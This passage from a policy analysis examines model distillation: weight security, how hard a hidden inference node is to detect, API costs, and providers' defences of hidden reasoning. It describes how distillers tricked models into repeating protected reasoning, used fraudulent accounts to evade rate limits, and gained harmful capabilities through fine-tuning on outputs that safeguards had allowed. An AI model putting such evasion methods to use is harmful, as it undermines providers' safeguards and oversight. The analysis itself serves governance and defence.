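| SL4 | routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Companies rarely say which level they meet. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker offered a personal guess that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, while a few had begun on parts of SL4. SL5 still seems some way off. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a task force developing prototypes to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt.

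Anthropic uses its own standard, ASL-3, to protect weights against attackers who don't work for a state. It brought the standard into force in May 2025 and narrowed it the same month. Previously, the only insiders the standard didn't cover were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. ASL-3 therefore requires less protection against insiders than SL3 does.

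In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to further strengthen its defences. It said Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic has not said which RAND level its defences now meet. In November it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks, and chief executive Dario Amodei warned that he could extend the delay if security progress by January was not good enough (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

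It is therefore reasonable to assume that a leading laboratory can probably stop ordinary criminals, but that a determined intelligence service has a realistic chance of stealing the weights. Such a service is also the attacker most likely to own a server rack and to keep secret what runs on it.

### Leaks so far

In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models, with up to 65 billion parameters, only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone leaked the weights by posting a download link on the message board 4chan, and within days hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops.

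In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, confirmed that it was one of the company's older models and that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

Neither leak is strong evidence of how much delay a secret architecture would cause. Meta had published LLaMA's design and code, and Mistral had built Miqu on Meta's Llama 2, so existing software could run both models. The files were also small. LLaMA's largest model took up about 130 GB at 16 bits, less than a quarter of the smallest case in the table above.

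Miqu's history shows that a developer's security depends on everyone else who holds a copy of the weights. This matters more now that laboratories rent many of their chips. If Anthropic runs Claude on the chips it rents from SpaceX, copies of the weights will be stored in a competitor's data centre.

No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights by early December 2026. The publicly known cases involved access to running models. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

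This lack of confirmed cases is fairly good evidence that nobody has posted a frontier model online, because thousands of people would have downloaded it and told others. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has stolen one quietly. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became famous because the leakers shared the weights, but a thief who wanted a private teacher model would have strong reason to keep the weights secret. The victim might not know about the theft, or might tell only its government.

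The distillation campaigns are some indirect evidence that the six companies reportedly behind them had no stolen copy of a comparable model, at least when the campaigns took place. A company that already had the weights of Claude or GPT would have less reason to collect answers through an API on such a scale and risk exposure. The campaigns don't show whether an intelligence service has stolen a model, since it might not share the model with commercial companies.

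## Whether a privately run teacher can be seen from outside

An inspector who cannot read a private teacher's prompts has to look for the machines running it, through their electricity use, their purchase or the people who maintain them. This is true whether the teacher's weights are open or stolen. These signs are weaker for smaller operations, and an operation running a teacher can be very small.

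The test case is one node of eight H200s running R1 continuously for 30 days. At the speed in NVIDIA's guide, it would generate about 30 billion tokens, almost four times the standard job. That takes 5,760 GPU-hours, or about $11,800 in rent. Buying the node would probably cost at least $250,000, since Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. The machine is heavy but not large. The H100 version of NVIDIA's own eight-chip server is 36 cm high, 48 cm wide and 90 cm deep, and weighs 130 kg.

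The table gives the smallest operation that each signal can be expected to reveal, and what an inspector would learn about the test node.

| Signal | Smallest operation | The test node |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to declare a cluster | above 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB | exempt |
| Electricity, own meter | about 16 chips, perhaps fewer | might stand out |
| Electricity, shared meter | depends on the building | fails |
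| Satellite images | about 10,000 H100s | fails |
| Sales records | a few chips, if sellers report them | buyer, but not use |
| Location checks | one chip | place, but not use |
| Cloud customer checks | one customer | payer, but not use |
| Workload monitoring | one chip | permitted inference |
| Informants | no minimum | few people know |

### Why nobody has to declare the node

The test node is below the draft treaty's machine limit, the strictest in the published proposals. But the draft counts all chips in the same place together, so a second H200 node in the building would bring the total memory to 2,256 GB, and both nodes would have to move to a declared facility. The two looser limits, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, are about 13 and 126 times the node's speed.

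Limits on training compute would not apply either. Even if generating answers counted as training, the month's answers would take between 2 and 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, depending on how the software handles attention. That is at most half the draft's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP. The EU does count compute used to generate synthetic data, but 5 × 10²¹ FLOP is a two-thousandth of its 10²⁵ threshold.

The draft treaty could expose the data later, when a student is trained on it. Anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP must give the inspectors all the training data, which would include the traces. But with DeepSeek's recipe, a student would need more than about 130 billion parameters to reach that threshold. The draft also lists data generation among the "methods used to create frontier models", but it sets numerical thresholds only for training.

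### Electricity and heat

NVIDIA gives the H200 node a maximum power draw of about 10.2 kilowatts. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that an H100 node with the same rating draws about 80% of that maximum in practice, and that cooling adds another 60% to that draw. On those figures, the test node uses 8 kilowatts, or 13 with cooling. The total with cooling is as much as 11 average American homes use, and comes to about 9 megawatt-hours over the month.

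The test node's power use would be conspicuous in a house. Sacramento's public utility used to send police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, to help them find cannabis growers. The node uses more than three times that much.

A teacher is harder to detect on business premises. Parshall examined hidden training sites of 16 chips, which draw about 26 kilowatts, and found that they would usually stand out if they had their own meter. The main clue is that a node draws nearly the same power all the time, whereas most businesses use much less at night, so their average is about half their peak. In one set of measurements, only 6 of 796 buildings had an average above 90% of their peak in a typical month. About 85% of American commercial meters already record use at least once an hour, so utilities have the data to look for this pattern.

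This is weaker evidence for a single node. The 796 buildings all averaged at least 50 kilowatts, four times as much as the test node, so they show little about how common flat loads are at 13 kilowatts. Some ordinary businesses also have flat loads, and Koopmanschap and Barten mention telephone exchanges and shops with a lot of refrigeration. The size of the load doesn't distinguish the node either, since 84% of American commercial buildings average less than 25 kilowatts and many of them must use about as much as the node.

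The signal fails completely when one meter covers a whole office block, university or factory. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites where a 16-chip installation would make up less than a fifth of the load, and concludes that inspectors would have to visit such sites at random. Random visits would work well against large training runs, which would need many sites. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 130, so fewer than 3,000 visits a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them within two years.

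A teacher needs only one site. To have a 95% chance of finding it, inspectors would have to visit 95% of the candidates:

0.95 × 235,000 ≈ 223,000 visits.

The American workplace-safety agency OSHA makes about 30,000 inspections a year. An agency of that size would need more than seven years to do this, while the test node finishes in a month.

Measurements further up the grid don't help much. Parshall found that at a substation meter with a load of about a megawatt, ordinary daytime jumps of 30 to 53 kilowatts would hide even a 16-chip site switching on. At night, the test node's 13 kilowatts would be three to four times the usual noise, but the meter would show only that something had started up. These figures need checking because Parshall says AI wrote the appendices with the detailed analysis.

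British Columbia's power company found thousands of hidden cannabis farms by comparing the power it sent out with the power recorded on customers' meters, and it cut electricity theft by over 80%. Parshall estimates that each farm used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The comparison reveals stolen electricity, so it would not reveal a node on a normal account, whose power is counted in both figures.

### Satellite images

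Satellites are useful for finding data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a 2025 classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The smallest of these four used 0.5 megawatts, almost 40 times as much as the test node.

The limit on detection comes mainly from cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt data centre usually has large chillers or rows of cooling towers, which look out of place on a small building. At one megawatt, the chillers look like those of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container and needs only packaged air-conditioning units, which 43% of American commercial buildings have. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but the exterior still looks ordinary, so better cameras are unlikely to reveal a single node inside a building.

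### Sales records and location checks

Records of who bought the chips are more promising because they don't depend on how much power the site uses. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which is still enough for 125,000 nodes like the test case.

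Seven of the eight proposals they compare include a registry of chip locations. Scher and colleagues would register every cluster above their threshold and update the list at least every 90 days. For smaller purchases, under their draft, governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, but buyers would not have to register each chip. A newly bought H200 node should therefore leave a record that an inspector could use to question the buyer, though a university that bought the node to study proteins would leave the same record.

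Location checks are meant to find smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a security mechanism on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip itself as the possible methods. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements.

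Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) expected the final text in December as part of the annual defence bill. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the March version makes inspections optional and describes them only as "periodic", so the owner might know when to expect one.

If the bill passes, location checks could expose a test node smuggled into a country under export controls. They would not flag a node in an approved country or one that never left the United States, and even a perfect location check can't show which model a chip is running.

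### Rented nodes and customer checks

A distiller can also rent the node from a cloud company, which knows who is paying. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. This would help enforce a ban on particular customers, such as sanctioned companies. It would not reveal that a customer was a distiller if they had a valid company and placed an $11,800 order, which is a normal amount to spend on computing.

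The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put most cloud data centres under continuous monitoring because they are far above its threshold. Inspectors would then have physical access to the rented node and could attach their own sensors. What could inspectors learn from the sensor readings?

### Telling training from inference

Researchers have made good progress on recognising training from outside the chip. During training, the chips process a batch of examples, work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, and update the parameters. Inference involves only the first step. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update is especially easy to recognise. They expect the update to depend mostly on memory speed, which would make the chip briefly draw less power.

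The power used by a large training run also rises and falls in a regular pattern that a meter on the whole building can detect. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, explain that the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. In inference, answers start and finish at different times, so the power varies without a regular pattern.

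In a third experiment, reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded a chip doing permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The detector needed no examples of training.

| Study | Sensor | Tested on | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | probe on the chip's power cable | one H200, 17 models | 97% of recordings classified correctly | part of the 3% error |
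| Kimpson | probe on the chip's power cable | one H200, one very small model | at least 99.9% of training windows flagged | 0.6% while generating text, 0.1% while idle |
| Kimpson and colleagues | meter for the whole site | simulated data centre | at least 96% of undisguised training detected | 1% |

The studies also tested attempts to disguise training. Gargiulo and Kulp detected three of four disguises at least 99% of the time. They detected the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, and an extra rule raised that to at least 98%. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the best disguise escaped detection in 13% of runs over a full day, and small-scale tests suggest it would require 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. The results need confirming on real clusters, since two of the studies used a single chip and the third used none. Still, hiding training in a monitored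 data centre looks risky and expensive.

None of this helps much against a teacher, because generating traces is inference. Kimpson's detector classifies reading prompts and writing answers as permitted work, so a teacher should cause no more alarms than an ordinary chatbot. Even a perfect detector would label it as inference, so the inspector would have no reason to intervene.

### Why data generation looks like ordinary business

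A commercial service and a distiller can run the same model with the same software and chips; the difference is in how the text is used afterwards.

Unlike a typical chatbot service, data generation keeps the load high at night, uses very large batches, and may repeat the same question sixteen times. But companies that summarise documents in bulk or test new models also run large, steady batches. None of the three power studies tested whether data generation can be distinguished from other inference, so there are no error rates for that task. Repeated questions would be the best clue, but finding them means reading the customer's prompts.

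A privately run teacher is even harder to detect from its network traffic. At full speed the test node outputs roughly 0.4 megabits of text per second, less than a video call uses. Training across several nodes needs far more traffic between chips, so Scher and colleagues suggest using slow network cables to allow inference while preventing training. Such cables would hardly affect a teacher that fits in one node.

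In a monitored facility, the power sensors would probably detect the student's training when it begins. But all of DeepSeek's students were small enough to train without approval under the draft treaty, so an inspector would have detected two permitted activities, running the teacher and then training the student.

### People who know about it

Informants can reveal what the work is for, which no sensor in these studies can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible and available in under a year. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include whistleblower protections.

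One node is hard to detect from its staffing because one competent engineer could run the job. Parshall assumes about one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips, which gives the test node a 4% chance of needing a technician during the month it runs.

However, a distillation project usually involves more people than running the node does. Somebody has to choose the questions and train the student, and colleagues may ask where 800,000 worked answers came from. In a company with dozens of AI staff, a whistleblower is probably the most realistic way for an inspector to learn about a private teacher. Whistleblowers are a much less reliable source when a single person or a disciplined intelligence service runs the teacher.

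### Traces from scattered machines

The work can be spread across many sites, as Prime Intellect, a company that organises AI work on other people's machines, has shown twice. Its *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) describes two million R1 answers that volunteers generated on H200 nodes around the world. The company capped each answer at 12,000 tokens and kept about 900,000 of the answers for fine-tuning.

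Contributors supplied "60,000 exaFLOPs", or 6 × 10²² FLOP. This is much more than the answers should have needed. Even if all two million had reached the cap, the simple formula gives

2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁶ × 12,000) ≈ 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The most likely explanation is that Prime Intellect counted what the chips could have done at full speed. If so, the project used about 17,000 GPU-hours, or three months on one node. The counting method matters for anyone who wants to regulate inference by FLOP, because SYNTHETIC-1 would be six times over the draft treaty's monitoring threshold if chip capacity is counted, but well under it if only useful arithmetic is.

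The second project was larger and faster. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports four million traces from 1,253 chips, over 1,250 of which joined in three days. The chips included 49 nodes of eight H200s and 43 nodes of eight H100s, and many of the other 517 were consumer graphics cards. A newer version of R1 answered the harder fine-tuning questions, while three smaller models attempted the rest. R1 ran either on one H200 node or across two eight-chip nodes with less memory, which passed intermediate results to each other. At the speed in NVIDIA's guide, the 49 H200 nodes alone could finish the standard job in about four hours.

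Traces suit this arrangement because each answer is independent of the others. A central server only has to send out questions, collect text and check that contributors ran the assigned model. Prime Intellect's check took about a twenty-fifth as much compute as generating the answers again.

Each H200 site would physically look like the test node. The draft treaty covers chips that are "networked to perform workloads together", so the whole network might legally count as one cluster, but an inspector would still need to discover that the sites were connected.

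A scattered network gives inspectors more chances to find it. With 49 hidden sites among Parshall's 235,000 candidates, about 14,000 random visits would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 223,000 for a single site. More people would also know about the network. Prime Intellect announced its projects publicly and thanked many contributors by name, so the projects are evidence that scattered generation works, but not that anyone could keep it secret.

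### Lowering the threshold

The most direct response is to require smaller clusters to be declared. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. The test node has exactly 8, so a rule for clusters above that number would still miss it unless the memory limit fell as well. A rule for clusters with more than 640 GB of memory would cover the node but not eight H100s, which have exactly 640 GB and can run R1 at four bits.

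Smaller teachers are even harder to detect. The limit would have to apply to individual chips to cover gpt-oss-120B, which fits on a single H100. Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of 16 chips to be challenging to find, and say that finding any cluster below 100 may be "quite difficult".

Under a lower limit, universities, small companies and some hobbyists would have to move their machines to a monitored facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this acceptable because many people already rent computers in the cloud. It would be a bigger loss for a hospital or law firm that bought its own node to keep confidential data in the building.

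The machines would still be doing permitted work. To identify a teacher, inspectors would need to know what the customers were asking. The draft treaty lets them require a declaration of each workload and rerun parts of the workload. A sample of thousands of mathematics problems, each with several answers, would be fairly convincing evidence of data generation. But inspectors would have to apply the same check to other customers, including those with private conversations or trade secrets.

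### Accounting for every chip

A second approach is to track each chip from the factory and have it report how much it is used. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips would work at any threshold because chip production is concentrated in a few companies. *Keep the Future Human* proposes hardware that reports its computing to its owner and an international agency.

This would give an inspector a complete list of places to visit, which is much better than random inspections. It would also show that the test node had run at full load for a month, but not why, so the inspector would still have to ask the owner or examine the workload.

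The technology isn't ready for use against a determined state. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand covert tampering, and expect adding them to existing chips to take another one or two years. Chips without a known owner would stay outside the system until someone found them.

For ordinary users, the main drawbacks are loss of privacy and control. Some versions would let an authority switch chips off remotely, which a hacker or a hostile government might abuse. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a less intrusive option, in which secure hardware proves specific facts about a workload without revealing the customer's code or data. A customer might be able to prove that no training took place, but they could still be running a teacher. Proving that nobody will later train on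 the output is much harder, because that depends on what happens after the text leaves the chip.

### Restricting the publication of weights

Governments could instead stop companies from publishing the weights of strong new models. This would not require finding any machines, so the size of the node would not matter. It would also become more effective over time, because the open teachers that people have already downloaded would fall further behind the best closed ones.

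It would not affect existing copies of R1, Kimi K3 and similar models, which are already good enough to produce useful student models. All the major countries with AI companies would have to take part, since the strongest open models are Chinese and anyone can download them.

This option would probably do the most harm to ordinary users. Researchers would lose the ability to study and modify strong new models, and companies could no longer run them on confidential data without trusting a provider. Customers would have fewer alternatives when an API provider raised its prices or closed their account. Stolen weights would also become more valuable, because thieves and their customers would have no recent open model to use instead.

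## What the API route costs and what it returns

A distiller who uses an API needs no AI chips, only a computer that sends questions and saves the answers, so there is no node for an inspector to find. The standard job of 8 billion tokens comes to about 33 gigabytes of text, which fits on a phone. Collecting it in 30 days means receiving about 3,100 tokens per second. If the provider's model writes each answer at 60 tokens per second, this requires about 50 simultaneous requests, which any laptop can handle. The distiller is limited by the price, the provider's rate limits, and whether the provider permits the work.

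### The price of the standard job

Providers charge separately for input tokens (the prompt) and output tokens, and quote both prices per million tokens:

cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000.

At about 120 tokens each, 800,000 mathematics questions come to roughly 0.1 billion input tokens. They cost less than $1,000 even at $10 per million, so the output accounts for almost the whole bill. At $25 per million output tokens, the standard job costs

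8,000,000,000 × $25 ÷ 1,000,000 = $200,000.

OpenAI's *Pricing* listed that rate in September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra in batch mode, where a customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. Batch mode costs half the standard price at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the delay hardly matters for distillation.

The table's rates for the Claude models come from Anthropic's *Pricing*. The rates for OpenAI's newest model come from *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) in TrustList, a software directory. Google's rate for Gemini 4 Argon is the one due to apply from 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026).

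| Model | Output price per million tokens | Standard job, list price | Standard job, batch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $320,000 | $160,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $320,000 | $160,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $160,000 | $80,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $20 | $160,000 | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.20 | $9,600 | $4,800 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.50 | $4,000 | $2,000 |

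At list price, running the standard job on either of the two most expensive models costs more than buying a node of eight H200s. A serious company could afford the job on any of the models, and prices are falling. Anthropic still lists the older Claude Opus 4 at $75 per million output tokens, so the same job would cost $600,000 with that model, almost four times as much as with Opus 5.5. A small set of 1,000 traces costs only $400 with Fable 5.2.

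The cheapest models cost about as much as renting chips for R1. They may also be better teachers than their position in the table suggests, since Guha et al. and Griot et al. both got equal or better students from weaker teachers.

The main uncertainty in the bill is the length of the answers. The standard job assumes 10,000 tokens per answer, but a single answer from GPT-6.2 Astra can reach 128,000. Providers bill the model's written reasoning as output, even if the customer never sees it. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) confirms this for Claude. Customers can't avoid the charge with GPT-6.2 Astra, because its API rejects requests that turn reasoning off.

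When an API charges for tokens it doesn't return, the visible text costs much more than the list price suggests. If the model writes 10,000 tokens at $40 per million and the customer receives only 1,000, the customer pays $400 per million tokens received.

### The price of agent trajectories

Agent work costs more because each request contains the whole conversation so far, and the provider bills all of it as input each time. The 200,000 coding trajectories, at 80,000 tokens and 50 turns each, come to about 400 billion input tokens. With Opus 5.5 at $4 per million, the input costs $1.6 million, and the 4 billion tokens that the model writes add $80,000.

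Prompt caching cuts this by about 85%. The provider keeps the conversation's KV cache between requests. It charges $5 per million tokens to store new text for five minutes and $0.20 per million to reuse it. Storing 16 billion tokens costs $80,000, and reusing the rest costs about $77,000. Including output, the agent job costs about $237,000 on Opus 5.5 and $397,000 on Fable 5.2.

The cache can expire during a test suite that runs for more than five minutes. Caching the text for an hour instead costs $8 per million tokens and raises the Opus total to about $285,000. Batch mode is less useful here than for reasoning traces, because the agent can't take its next step until the previous answer arrives. If 31% of attempts succeed, as in the set from Ahmad and colleagues, 200,000 successful trajectories would cost over $750,000 on Opus 5.5, even with the cheaper five-minute cache.

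### Open models on someone else's machines

A distiller can also pay a hosting company to run an open-weights model. This needs no more hardware than using Claude or GPT, but it is much cheaper because anyone can download the weights and compete on price. Generating a million output tokens with R1 on a rented H200 node costs about $0.40, so an efficient host can charge a low price and still make a profit.

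DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 in early 2025. At that price, the standard job costs $17,500, about a ninth of the batch price for Fable 5.2. A newer, larger model such as Kimi K3 would cost more to host because it uses nearly three times as many active parameters per token as R1.

The customer also gets more for the money. R1 writes its reasoning as ordinary text, so a host can return the complete trace. R1's licence expressly allows people to train other models on its output, although the host may set its own terms.

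Distilling from an open model run by an outside host may be the version of the API route that is hardest for an inspector to detect. The host can see the prompts but has little reason to look for distillation, because it doesn't own the model being copied. The distiller has no chips to declare, and its traffic mixes with that of the host's other customers on machines that would be busy anyway. The main drawback for the distiller is that open models are less capable than the best closed ones.

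### How fast one account can collect

Providers limit how many requests and tokens each customer may use per minute. Anthropic has three standard tiers, called Start, Build and Scale, and negotiates higher limits with large customers. For any limit on output tokens, the time needed is

days = total output tokens ÷ (tokens allowed per minute × 1,440).

The limits in this table are illustrative, and the daily bill uses Fable 5.2's list price.

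| Output tokens allowed per minute | Days for the standard job | Daily bill |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 111 | $2,900 |
| 200,000 | 28 | $11,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | $57,600 |

A rate limit slows data collection from a single account but seldom makes it impossible, and it is even less of an obstacle for someone with many accounts. Anthropic says a campaign by Alibaba peaked at almost three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about one request per account every 100 seconds, a rate an ordinary business customer could easily reach.

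### Reasoning that customers pay for but don't see

Closed providers used to worry mainly about people copying a model's answers, but they now put more effort into protecting the reasoning that comes before the answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls this reasoning "protected reasoning" and warns that it can help others reproduce a model's abilities.

The model may need its reasoning later in the conversation, so the provider can't delete it after each answer. Anthropic's API returns a summary and a coded reference instead of the full reasoning. The customer's software sends the reference back with the next request, and Anthropic's software uses it to retrieve the full reasoning for the model.

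Distillers have got around this protection by manipulating the conversation so that the model repeats its earlier reasoning in an ordinary answer. Both companies have responded by tying the reasoning more closely to the conversation that produced it. Anthropic stops API accounts created after 31 August 2026 from changing what came before the reasoning in conversations with Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI's API discards the reasoning if the customer edits an earlier message. OpenAI also scans the model's commands to outside tools in case they contain reasoning.

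These measures seem to work well against known methods. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%.

The change in OpenAI's success rate would greatly affect the price of a full trace. If every attempt costs as much as a standard trace, or $0.40 at GPT-6.2 Astra's list price, each full trace costs $0.74 at a 54% success rate and $200 at 0.2%. At the 0.2% rate, 1,000 full traces would cost $200,000 and 800,000 would cost $160 million.

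A real distiller would test many methods on a small scale and use only those that worked, so a new weakness could quickly bring the price back down. Anthropic has made such testing somewhat more expensive. Since 24 September it has charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. It also tightens the usage limits on accounts that keep trying.

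### What the hidden reasoning is worth

Anthropic tested how much a student model loses when it trains on summaries. One student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summarised reasoning, and both were then tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's October post, gives the results.

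The student with the full reasoning solved 402 of 500 problems (80.4%), and the student with the summaries solved 359 (71.8%). Chance differences between two such scores on a test of this size are usually below about five points, so the 8.6-point gap is probably real. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it helps to justify hiding text that customers pay for.

Two other results support this. O'Shei reports that OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security work, and that those given the exact reasoning outperformed those given high-level summaries. The students had also gone through a little reinforcement learning, which evidently did not make up for the missing detail. OpenAI has the same commercial interest as Anthropic. Griot and colleagues, who used open teachers, do not have that interest, and their students also scored lower when a second model had compressed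 the traces.

Summaries are more likely to do harm by skipping steps the student needs to learn, such as noticing a mistake and going back to fix it, than by being short. A teacher that reasons briefly still writes down every step it takes, and gpt-oss-120B's naturally short traces taught at least as well as Qwen's longer ones.

The student trained on summaries still scored well, at 71.8%. The gap measures what the full reasoning adds to the summaries, so it doesn't show how much the student learned from them. Hiding the reasoning makes a closed teacher less useful, but a developer with access only to summaries may still train a good student.

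### What answers alone can teach

Tasks such as writing and translation need little written reasoning, so the visible answer contains most of what the student has to learn.

Coding agents also reveal much of their method through their actions. A command must reach the customer's computer to run, so the provider can't hide it. The record shows which files the teacher opened, what it changed, which tests failed and what it tried next. The hidden reasoning would explain why it took each step, but a student can still learn from the sequence of steps and their results.

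Closed models are also useful for checking training data and model outputs. Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) used Claude to judge other models' outputs, filter training data and write new tasks. It says Xiaomi used Claude to judge the quality of answers. A verdict or score can be a few tokens long and needs no visible reasoning. A developer could combine an open teacher's full traces with a closed model's verdicts, so that the closed model affects the student without writing any of its training text.

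Some researchers have tried to replace the missing reasoning. In trace inversion, a separate model writes plausible reasoning to fit a question and its visible answer, and the student trains on that text. The invented reasoning may not match the teacher's, but it may be good enough for the student if it leads clearly to the right answer. Hiding the original reasoning is therefore a weaker barrier for problems whose answers are easy to explain in hindsight. It should be a stronger barrier for long tasks where many of the important decisions don't show in the final answer.

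### Changing the output, and who bears the cost

A provider could also show the reasoning but alter it to make it less useful for training a student model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. Before the teacher picks each token, the method slightly raises the probability of candidates that would make a student worse if it trained on them. It estimates this effect with a small stand-in model. The trace still reads fairly normally and usually reaches the right answer.

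The teacher becomes less accurate as the provider makes the changes stronger. The provider can't tell which customers will train on the text, so it would have to give everyone the worse output or guess which customers should get it. A distiller who checks answers could discard traces with wrong answers, but the traces with correct answers would still contain the altered reasoning. Summaries avoid this loss of accuracy, which may help explain why the large providers prefer them.

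Summaries of the reasoning also have a drawback for ordinary customers. O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents. He says the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so hiding it may let a mistake continue longer before anyone stops it. This is a serious objection for a company whose agents can delete files or send payments. A good summary would preserve some of the warning signs, but the customer can't check it against the original.

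Anthropic's other defences affect legitimate developers too. Some have had to update their software because they can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic's classifier for extraction attempts wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand, according to 许. At that rate, a customer who sends a million requests could have several hundred blocked by mistake and still pay for them.

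When Fable 5 came out, it sent requests flagged as distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them, according to Finout, a company that helps businesses manage cloud costs. It did the same with requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. In each case, it told the user about the switch and charged the lower Opus price. Together, these flags affected fewer than 5% of sessions. For a distiller, the switch means that part of the dataset comes from a weaker teacher than the one they chose.

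Providers also lose revenue when they block distillers. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers and given up meaningful revenue. At Opus 5.5's prices, a trillion tokens would bring in between $4 million and $20 million, depending on the mix of input and output. Anthropic admits that providers have an incentive to do nothing, since distillers are paying customers and defences are expensive. A smaller provider that needs the revenue may well choose not to block them.

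### Permission

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, citing national security. If an account shows signs of reselling or of use from an unsupported country, Anthropic may ask the holder to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail.

Such rules deter companies that have a reputation or a contract to lose. They are hard to enforce against anyone else, because the provider has to find out who the customer really is and what happens to the text afterwards.

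A developer can also get the text without an account. Anthropic says that some resellers of access to Claude save their users' conversations and sell them, and that SenseTime bought such transcripts for its distillation work. The buyer pays a data vendor's price and avoids the provider's rate limits. But the buyer can't choose the questions, so these conversations are a poor substitute for a planned set of difficult problems.

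### Dangerous abilities from harmless answers

Closed models refuse many requests about weapons or hacking, and classifiers block others. These safeguards check one request or answer at a time. A student model learns from hundreds of thousands of answers together, so it might gain a dangerous ability even if each answer was harmless.

Anthropic reports that, in its own research, a student distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. Its explanation is that the student picks up general reasoning ability, which is useful for almost any task. Its September report gives no scores for this finding, so it is evidence that the effect exists but doesn't show how large it is.

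Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, trained open models on answers that a closed model's safeguards had allowed. The training closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry performance between the original open model and a frontier model without safeguards. Stronger teachers and larger datasets increased the effect.

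A gain of 40% is substantial, but more than half of the gap remains. Some of the gain may come from better use of chemistry knowledge the student model already had, in which case a model that started with less knowledge would gain less. The study covers only chemistry, and its result may not carry over to biology, where practical laboratory skill matters a great deal, or to hacking, where the student can be trained on the results of its own attempts against software.

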